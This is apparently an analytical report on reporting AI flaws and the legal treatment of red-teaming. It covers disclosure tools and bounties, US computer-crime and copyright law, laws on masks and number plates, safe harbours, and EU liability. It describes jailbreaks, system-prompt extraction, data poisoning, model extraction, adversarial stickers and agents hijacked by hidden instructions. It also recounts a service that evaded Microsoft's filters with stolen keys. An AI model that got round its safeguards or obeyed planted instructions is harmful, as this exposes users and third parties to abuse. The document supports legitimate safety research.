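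Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then built part of the system, described in *FLARE-AI*, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let finders stay anonymous, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A report can therefore protect one company's customers while leaving other companies' customers exposed.

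FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, accepts any AI flaw. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs her to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, she fills in at least six fields and gets a report that computers can sort. She then chooses which developers, security bodies and databases should receive it.

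Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their tool could save most of that time, but it helps only with the early steps. Each recipient still decides whether the flaw is in scope, whether to repair it and whether to pay. A broad intake might even add to the triage backlog. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre also warn that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers, so the tool stores none by default.

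### What had changed by late 2026

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Its makers had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but this did not commit any company to anything. The coordination centre was still a proposal, although members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed to share some information about weaknesses with each other.

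Individual companies have widened the range of flaws they accept. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI problems that do not count as security flaws, including hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though private programmes accept them for subjects such as biology. Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google drafted the scale used to rate a jailbreak's severity, which is based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

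In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that three other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company's staff acted on his message.

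Companies that pay for jailbreaks usually require finders to keep them confidential. OpenAI's biology programme puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a confidentiality agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's paid programme forbids finders to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are repaired, and neither company makes clear whether a finder may warn other developers. Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, tell other companies and publish after agreeing on the timing. Finders who need the money therefore give up the right to warn the public, at least until the company consents.

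Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the agreements keep dangerous details confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want companies to publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks, because a company that advertises a model's safeguards has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor.

Such terms would do less for people harmed by ordinary mistakes. OpenAI will consider rewarding flaws outside its list if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who showed that a chatbot gave worse medical answers in Zulu than in English would have evidence of harm, but fixing the problem might take years of collecting better training text. She would probably get no reward, and people who ask in Zulu would keep getting worse answers.

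## When testing or evading a system is treated as an offence

A researcher whose report falls outside a company's scope list loses only the reward. If the company also objects to how she found the flaw, it can close her account, sue her or complain to the police. In the United States, her risk depends mainly on a computer-crime law from the 1980s, a copyright law from 1998 and the terms she accepted when she opened the account. People who try to fool a surveillance system face other rules, such as laws on masks and number plates.

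### What counts as breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. The Justice Department long argued that people exceed their access when they use a computer for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime.

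In June 2021, in Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not cover someone who obtains information for an improper purpose if he is otherwise authorised to access it (Gibson Dunn, 2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that he had permission to search for his work. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", under which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it.

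Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not say how a wrongdoer must get past a gate. In a footnote, Barrett also left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. Suppose a researcher jailbreaks a chatbot using a paid account whose terms forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards. If only technical barriers count, she was free to send any message the system accepted. If terms count too, a prosecutor could argue that she had no authority to send the jailbreak message.

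In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. The trial judge held that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), though other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

In May 2022 the U.S. Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds flaws in order to extort a device's owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult a specialist office before they bring any charge under the Act. Breaking a website's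 terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, is not enough for a federal charge under the policy.

The definition might not cover someone who tests a lender's model for bias. A model that scores women too low is unfair, but it may still be secure, unlike a chatbot that reveals customers' addresses. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, made this point in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026), saying the policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne has asked the department for guidance on AI. Until the department provides it, its position on terms of service probably protects researchers who test for bias more than its definition of research does.

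The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it does not affect civil suits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that some state anti-hacking laws are broader than the federal one.

Researchers also risk civil suits. In July 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. The suit included a claim under the CFAA. A federal judge dismissed it the following March and found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. By then the group had spent nearly eight months defending itself, which would be much harder for a doctoral student.

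### Four attacks under the law

In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues examined how American law might treat attacks on machine learning. They began with another part of the CFAA, which punishes people who knowingly send code or information that damages a computer. On their reading, a prosecutor could argue that the altered cheque in their example is such code, because the bank's computer turns the picture into data and then pays out too much. Stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign could count too.

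Data poisoning fits this part of the Act more easily, because the poisoned examples change the model itself. The Act is harder to apply to systems that are supposed to learn from everyone. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse, mostly by talking to it. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask when an innocuous message becomes malicious, and when a model that learns from conversation is damaged. The volunteers who would take out and repay loans to correct a bank's model raise a similar problem, since every record they add is true.

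Van Buren was about access, so it left the rules on damage in place. But it weakened the 2018 paper's suggestion that terms of service could fill gaps where the Act's wording was unclear. Barrett also described the damage covered by the Act as technological harm, such as corrupted files, whereas Siva Kumar and colleagues had counted the money the bank lost. Damage is harder to prove under Barrett's description, because a model that misreads one cheque still works as it did before.

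A narrow reading of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does little for a cheque forger, who has committed fraud anyway. It matters more to a protester who wears printed glasses to evade facial recognition and has taken nothing. In 2020 Siva Kumar, Albert and two colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would read the Act narrowly, and argued that this would improve the security of machine learning in the long run.

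The 2018 paper applied copyright law to attacks that copy something. Copyright does not protect facts, even if they were expensive to collect, so an attacker who uses model inversion to recover a table of patients' ages and doses probably infringes nothing. The owner of a picture or sound recording would have a better chance in court. But the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so an employee whose face an attacker reconstructs from the system at an office gate would often have no copyright claim.

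Companies have even more difficulty using the law against model extraction. Copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does, so a rival's copy that behaves the same way but runs on different code is unlikely to infringe. When researchers first demonstrated extraction in 2016, an affected company replied that intellectual-property law was "an important disincentive". Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that the company had assumed this without proof. Trade-secret law might help if a company took reasonable precautions. Terms of service might also help, but they bind only the account holder, not someone who downloads the copy after she publishes it.

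Two later cases on automated copying had different outcomes. In Compulife v. Newman, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that using an automated program to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could ask for a single quote. This kind of copying is similar to model extraction. In 2024, however, a trial judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from X's site, ruling that X could not use its terms of service to create something like a copyright of its own.

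| Attack | The 2018 reading | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Computer-crime law plausibly covers it | Terms of service add less, and damage is harder to show |
| Data poisoning | Plausibly covered, but unclear if the public trains the system | Little, since the model itself changes |
| Model inversion | Copyright protects pictures and sound, not facts | Little |
| Model extraction | Copyright probably does not cover it; trade-secret law or a contract might | Trade-secret claims look stronger, and some contract claims weaker |

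Courts have not ruled on most of these readings of the law. A company with a good lawyer can therefore threaten a researcher under several laws at once, and she has to decide whether to pay her own lawyer to find out if the threat is weak.

### The Copyright Office's refusal

Section 1201 of the copyright act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress added it in 1998 with film and music piracy in mind, but it can also cover software because programs are copyrighted works. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation. If a judge counted each of 10,000 test prompts separately, a researcher could owe between $2 million and $25 million, so even a small risk of liability might deter her.

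Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In 2023 a petitioner asked for another to let researchers study bias in generative AI. Supporters, including a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, then widened the request to cover research on "trustworthiness", including harmful and infringing answers. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the purpose now had no limit.

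The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the requested exemption. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, thought the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but she did not believe that section 1201 was preventing it. She narrowed the request to chatbots and similar services that run on a company's own computers, because the supporters had not shown that researchers had trouble with open models they can download. She then examined three barriers.

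- **Accounts.** Researchers whom a company has banned sometimes open new accounts. Most trial courts have held that someone who enters with a valid password has not circumvented the lock, even if she used the password without permission.
- **Rate limits.** These cap the number of requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers often add delays between requests, which amounts to obeying the limit. Others spread their requests over several internet addresses, and a court had rejected a section 1201 claim over a similar block on traffic.
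- **Safeguards.** A filter does not work like a lock that opens to one key, since an almost endless variety of prompts gets through and produces an answer. The system also appears to process a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

The supporters' evidence was about account bans. The image service Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist who was testing whether it reproduced scenes from films. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the fees. A team testing chatbots scaled down its work on Baidu's Ernie because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Perlmutter accepted that such measures hinder research, but nobody had produced a threat to sue under section 1201 or an example of research dropped for fear of being sued under it. She also worried that an exemption would imply that any research outside it was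 illegal.

She was also concerned about who would pay. Such an exemption would mostly cover testing on other people's servers, and each query to a large model costs money, so heavy testing might affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. Operators give a chatbot hidden standing instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. The agency considered tricking the chatbot into printing them to be circumvention of a technical measure. It supported an exemption, and gave more weight than Perlmutter did to academics' statements that the law discouraged them. It also asked her to read the existing security exemption as covering some of this research, since a biased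 answer might count as a flaw. She declined, partly because that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission.

The Library of Congress accepted her recommendation (Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters that the decision was not a comment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

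The refusal was better for researchers than it sounds, because it came with a long official argument that ordinary jailbreaks and second accounts do not break section 1201. But judges can disagree with it, and companies have begun to argue the opposite. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service, accused a Canadian rival of tricking its chatbot into revealing its system prompt, citing section 1201 among other laws. A commercial rival is not a good-faith researcher, but researchers use the same technique, so a court that accepted the claim would be ruling on their methods too.

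Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due in August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical-device repair, which has to go through the full process again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists good-faith security research among the renewals. The Office grouped the contested and new requests into ten classes. Supporters must file evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. Any exemption will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Researchers who want one for AI have to provide the evidence that was missing in 2024, which is evidence of actual work that section 1201 stopped.

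### Two things that companies have called hacking

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for training on its articles and attached a hundred examples of a model repeating them almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, saying that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results, and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The Times replied that the claim was "as irrelevant as it is false" and that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

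By OpenAI's account, nobody stole a password or entered a part of the system that was closed to customers. Under Van Buren, the only argument for calling this a crime is that a contract can put parts of a system off limits, and the Court left that question open. OpenAI did not ask the judge to punish the testing. It used the accusation mainly to suggest that the examples were unrepresentative, which is a fair point about how often ordinary users would see such answers but has little bearing on whether OpenAI copied the articles. The U.S. Copyright Office called the allegations "vague" and found no clear link between them and section 1201. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper's main copyright claims go ahead and dismissed some others.

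In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court made the case public the next month. Microsoft said they had run a "hacking-as-a-service" operation, in which they collected access keys stolen from paying customers of its AI service, built software that used those keys while avoiding Microsoft's filters, and sold the access to others with instructions. Buyers used this access to make harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities.

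The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. It was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors. Naming people abroad does not bring them to court, so the seizure was the most useful short-term result.

The stolen keys make the CFAA claim straightforward, whatever one thinks about the filters. Microsoft's section 1201 claim is less certain, because a stolen key is still valid and most trial courts do not treat using one as circumvention. The conduct in the two cases also harmed different people. The Microsoft defendants exposed the company's customers to bills and suspicion, and harmed the women in the pictures, who had no dealings with the service. The Times's prompts used some of OpenAI's computing time, which the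 newspaper had presumably paid for, and produced evidence against OpenAI.

A company that uses the word "hack" both for testing or evading its system and for theft stands to benefit, because readers associate the word with theft. A definition based on stolen credentials or forced entry would clearly separate the two, but one based on the company's terms would not, since both break those terms.

### Masks and number plates

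People who hide from a system have usually never had an account with it, so its terms of service do not bind them, but older laws about disguise may. New York passed one in 1845, after tenant farmers in costume had attacked officials who came to collect rent for their landlords. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld it against a Ku Klux Klan group that wanted to march in hoods. The state repealed the law in 2020, when it needed people to wear masks against Covid-19.

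In August 2024, after a year of pro-Palestinian protests, Nassau County, just east of New York City, made it a crime to wear a mask in public to conceal one's identity. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $1,000 fine. Masks worn for health or religious reasons are exempt. County leaders and police said that masks help people commit crimes and escape identification. The New York Civil Liberties Union said that some protesters need anonymity to avoid losing jobs or facing threats, and that officers would apply the law selectively. Disability campaigners sued, but a federal judge found that the exemption covered them and dismissed their case. In 2025 New York State adopted a narrower rule, which adds a charge for people who hide their faces while committing or fleeing from certain crimes.

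Supporters and opponents of mask bans both have a point. Masks stop witnesses from describing an attacker's face, but they also protect peaceful marchers from all being identified at once from camera footage. The state's version punishes mask-wearing only where there is another crime, so it gives the police most of what they say they need without punishing peaceful marchers.

Laws against concealing the face assume that the observer is a person. Printed glasses like those Sharif and co-workers made mislead facial recognition software but leave the wearer recognisable to an officer across the street. A prosecutor could argue that the wearer still intended to conceal her identity, and her lawyer could answer that anyone who knows her would have recognised her. The outcome would probably depend on the wording of each law.

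Florida's number-plate law leaves less room for that defence. Since October 2025 it has been a crime there to put any coating, cover or other material on a plate that interferes with recording its details or with people's ability to read it. The offence, previously a traffic infraction, now carries up to 60 days in jail, as does possessing a device designed to obscure a plate. Making or selling such a device carries up to a year, and using one to commit or escape from a crime is a felony.

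The Florida law was aimed at drivers who dodge tolls and criminals who hide their cars, but it also affects people who test plate readers, the cameras that record passing plates and check them against lists of wanted vehicles. In 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician who makes videos about technology, showed that printed patterns could make such software misread a plate that people could still read. The law has no exception for research, so a researcher who repeated this on her own car in Florida would risk arrest. If she sent the printed film to colleagues so that they could check her results, she might face the heavier charge for distributing it. She could still test the software on digitally altered photographs of plates, but this would not show whether the patterns work in rain, at speed or at night.

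Police forces value plate readers because they help find stolen cars, missing people and suspects, and drivers have always had to display a plate. A driver who can defeat the reader can also leave a fatal accident without being traced. Civil-liberties groups reply that storing every journey in a network is different from an officer writing down one suspicious plate. California's state auditor found in 2020 that 99.9% of the 320 million plate images held by the Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a watch list at the time. In 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office had been worried about her safety.

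Mistakes are also common enough to make independent testing worthwhile. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls at gunpoint because a plate reader had matched their car to a stolen motorcycle from another state. The city later paid the family $1.9 million. If a law deters outsiders from testing the cameras, drivers are left to discover such errors.

Under Van Buren, a police officer who sells a search of a licence plate database does not break the federal hacking law, though he may still be breaking other laws. Yet a Florida driver who coats her plate to stay out of such a database commits a crime even if she has done nothing else wrong.

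A reasonable compromise would be for Florida to keep its penalties for drivers on public roads but exempt tests on private land, or tests that a university has registered with the police beforehand. That would protect researchers, but not a driver who objects to being recorded. Her remedy would be a limit on how long the police may keep the data.

### Promises not to sue

Many researchers fear losing their accounts more than being taken to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. In a talk on the same subject, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre says researchers also worry that if they annoy a company, they may never get a job there.

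He and his co-authors proposed two kinds of protection in a March 2024 paper. A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the usual rules of disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. For example, universities or other outside bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions. They wanted both because legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions", a sentence the U.S. Copyright Office later quoted in its refusal. The Midjourney and Baidu cases support this argument, since in both the company closed accounts and sued nobody.

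Vouching favours people with institutions behind them. A professor can ask her university to vouch for her, but a musician who tests cameras in his garage has nobody to ask. Independent appeals would be fairer to him, though slower and more expensive for the company. Companies also have reason to worry that false claims of research would protect real attackers, as the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to educational programmes show.

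Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. Developers prefer to choose their own testers. OpenAI, for example, has a network of vetted red-teamers, and Johnson reports that some of them may work only five to ten hours a year.

Lawyers tell companies to test their own systems. At a 2026 conference session described in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026), one lawyer said that red teaming was becoming a legal standard, and speakers discussed how to keep the results confidential under attorney–client privilege. A company that hires its testers can therefore use the tests to show a regulator that it was careful, and may still keep unfavourable findings out of court. An outsider who finds the same flaw without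 permission risks a ban and may have to negotiate before she can tell anyone.

HackerOne published a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* lists what a company commits itself to when it adopts the text:

- It treats good-faith AI research as authorised.
- It takes no legal action against the researcher.
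- It grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid the work.
- It supports the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over authorised research.

The word "authorised" matters most because liability under the CFAA and many state laws depends on authorisation. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that a statement of authorisation may help distinguish a test from a data breach under some privacy laws. The Justice Department's policy is confined to security flaws, but Johnson notes that the framework also covers work on AI safety and unintended behaviour. Companies that adopt the framework can display a banner on their HackerOne page.

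The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts the safe harbour and builds its customer chatbot on a model rented from a developer that hasn't. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot has the bank's permission, but if the flaw lies in the model, the developer has promised her nothing. It could close her account with it, and the bank could only support her. HackerOne itself told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2024 that the reverse could happen too, because a developer might welcome testing while the businesses that run its model did not.

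Because AI products usually combine the work of several companies, this limit excludes a large share of the most important flaws, which spread from one model to many products. A developer could fix much of this problem by requiring its business customers to accept good-faith testing and by extending its promise to their products.

A voluntary promise also comes only from companies that want testing. A firm that scrapes faces has no reason to authorise testing by someone who wants to know whether it holds their picture, and a police force that buys plate readers is unlikely to let drivers try to fool them. A safe harbour for these people would have to come from legislation. Some state laws on frontier AI protect employees who report dangers, but those protections do not cover outside testers.

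### A defence written into law

Britain has neither a court decision like Van Buren nor a charging policy like the American one. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that one has no authority to do so, whatever the motive. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an American Express employee's access was unauthorised when she opened customers' accounts that were not assigned to her, even though her computer let her open them. British courts have also convicted police officers who looked people up on police databases without a policing reason, which is very nearly what Van Buren did.

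The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good-faith research. A security company that finds a criminal's server full of stolen passwords may commit an offence by opening it to see whose they are. The CyberUp Campaign, a group of British security companies, has asked for a statutory defence for years. The Home Office began reviewing the Act in 2021, and during 2025 ministers resisted an attempt in the House of Lords to add a defence through a data bill. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

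Portugal went further that month by changing its cybercrime law so that courts cannot punish researchers who look for vulnerabilities in the public interest, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, do no more than they need to and promptly report what they find. Soon after the owner fixes the flaw, they must also delete any data they obtained. Because the rule binds the state, researchers do not depend on each company's goodwill.

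Such a defence helps most with attacks that involve entry or damage. It would do less for somebody who tests a chatbot for racial bias, because bias may not count as a vulnerability there, just as it does not clearly count as one in Washington. It also would not stop a company from closing the tester's account.

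## What regulators require, and who pays when an attack succeeds

Attackers seldom compensate the people they harm, because they often live abroad, have no money or are never caught. The company that sold the system is easier to find and can usually pay. It may also be the only party that could have prevented the attack, but it has little reason to spend money on prevention if others bear most of the loss.

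In an invented example, a vendor can fix a weakness in its software for $2 million, which would cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. A breach would cost the vendor $5 million and its 400,000 users $40 million, or $100 each. On average, the fix saves the vendor 0.08 × $5 million = $0.4 million, and saves the vendor and users together 0.08 × $45 million = $3.6 million. The total savings exceed the cost of the fix, but the vendor would lose $1.6 million on average by making it. The table shows how the vendor's loss changes if it has to pay some of the users' losses.

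| Share of users' losses the vendor pays | Vendor's total loss in a breach | Average saving from the fix | Does the vendor gain by making it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $0.4 million | No |
| A quarter | $15 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Half | $25 million | $2.0 million | It breaks even |
| All | $45 million | $3.6 million | Yes |

Users could in theory pay for the fix themselves, since it is worth $8 to each of them and $4 from each would cover the vendor's shortfall. But they don't know each other, and most would never hear of the weakness.

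Lawmakers can order vendors to make their systems secure, or make vendors pay when an attack succeeds. An order works even if no victim sues, but the regulator has to know which fixes are worth making. Liability leaves that judgement to the vendor, who knows the system better, but in this example it changes nothing unless the vendor has to cover at least half of the users' losses. The EU uses both methods.

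### Duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties on vendors of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". Where appropriate, vendors must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

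Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without specifying how strong an attack a system has to withstand, and it tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Whoever writes those benchmarks will have a large say in which perturbations developers train their models against. Developers now make that choice alone, and it affects how many mistakes a model makes on ordinary inputs.

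Vendors must also state their systems' accuracy in the instructions. If hardening a model makes it less accurate, the vendor therefore has to declare the lower figure. Article 15 does not require a figure for each group of people, though Article 13 does "when appropriate". The instructions go to the operator, so a person the system wrongly refuses may never see them.

Many of the systems people try to fool are not high-risk under the Act. A lender's credit-scoring model is high-risk, but the Act excludes software that detects financial fraud, such as a bank's payment check, from that category. Police software that searches a crowd for faces is also high-risk, while a gate that only confirms that a visitor is who she claims to be generally is not. The courier at the office block therefore gains little from Article 15.

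The EU has also delayed these duties. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market generally come under the rules only if their makers change them significantly.

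Article 55 covers the largest general models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 250 times the figure for the small language model Llama 7B. Developers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 does not give outside researchers a right to test the models or a safe harbour if they do.

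A company that breaks these rules can face a fine, which goes to the government. In the invented example, the threat of a large enough fine might persuade the vendor to make the fix, but if a breach happened anyway, the users would still lose $40 million and would need a separate right to compensation to recover it.

### When software counts as a defective product

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer pays for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. Software counts as a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that this includes cloud services. The Directive replaces rules from 1985 for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a system that changes substantially through an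 update or continued learning counts as new from the time of the change.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide this. The recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) in the text published by the Council of the EU add that a security weakness can make a product defective. If an attacker exploits the defect, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. It can try to recover the money from the attacker, but bears the loss if the attacker cannot be found.

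Suppose that road stickers like those Keen Security Lab tested steered a car into an oncoming one. Tesla replied to the lab that the driver can take over. Under the Directive, the driver's slow reaction would not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owes the people in the other vehicle, because it would be a third party's omission. The driver's own compensation could be lower if he was at fault.

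All of them would first have to show that the car was defective. Under the recitals, a lapse of concentration is foreseeable and warnings cannot make a defective product safe, which would help their case. But a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect a car to cope with stickers placed to deceive it.

Vendors can make a similar argument about weaknesses that nobody knows how to repair. They can argue that people are not entitled to expect a chatbot that nobody can jailbreak, because nobody sells one. If courts accept this, victims will bear the losses from the weaknesses that the industry finds hardest to fix. Vendors will find it harder to argue that adversarial examples were undiscoverable. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but researchers have published on adversarial examples for more than a decade. Under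 the recitals, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a vendor is not excused because it hasn't read that research.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software it controls or from the lack of a security update it could have supplied. The Directive does not oblige vendors to issue updates, but a vendor that stops issuing them bears the risk. If the vendor supplies an update and the user negligently fails to install it, the user bears that risk.

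Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is inside somebody else's model. The Directive eases this in several ways:

- If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the vendor does not.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.
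- If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that it is defective.

The vendor can rebut each presumption with evidence. The rule on broken safety requirements probably connects the Directive to Article 15 of the AI Act, so a vendor that had done nothing about poisoning would start its defence at a disadvantage. But Article 15 has been postponed for high-risk systems, which also delays this help for victims. For AI in medical devices, the gap between the two laws will last nearly 20 months, although other safety rules for such devices already apply.

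The Directive also covers products that combine several companies' work. If a firm builds an assistant on a model rented from a developer, a person injured by a defect in the model can generally claim compensation from both companies. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

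### Losses that stay with the victim

Only people can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. They can also claim for money lost as a result of such harm, such as wages after an injury, but not for financial loss on its own. The table applies these rules to invented cases and assumes that the victim can prove a defect.

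| Attack | Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers steer a car into oncoming traffic | Injuries | Yes |
| Poisoned data makes hospital software recommend a wrong dose | Injury | Yes |
| Hidden instructions make an AI agent delete a family's photographs | Private data | Yes |
| The same agent deletes a shop's accounts | Business data | No |
| A jailbroken chatbot writes a forged letter from a bank | Savings | No |
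| Membership inference reveals a diagnosis | Privacy | Only if it causes a recognised psychological injury |
| A rival extracts a company's model | Sales | No |

Even when the Directive entitles a victim to compensation, the payment may be small. Each country decides whether to compensate distress, so a family whose lost photographs had no market value might receive little. Someone whose diagnosis leaked may receive more under data-protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

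Contracts decide many of the excluded cases. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to *Agents IA* (2026), an article on the French trade site ActuIA. The bank has a reasonable argument, because it did not build the agent and can't inspect it. But if an attacker hijacks the agent through a hidden instruction in a web page, the customer has done nothing unusual either. She would have to claim, outside the Directive, against the agent's maker, whose contract may limit what it owes her.

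Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at what the customer has paid. Suppose the vendor in the first example charges each of its 400,000 users $5 a year and limits each claim to a year's fee. Users could recover at most $2 million in total. A breach would cost the vendor $7 million, and the fix would save it only $0.56 million.

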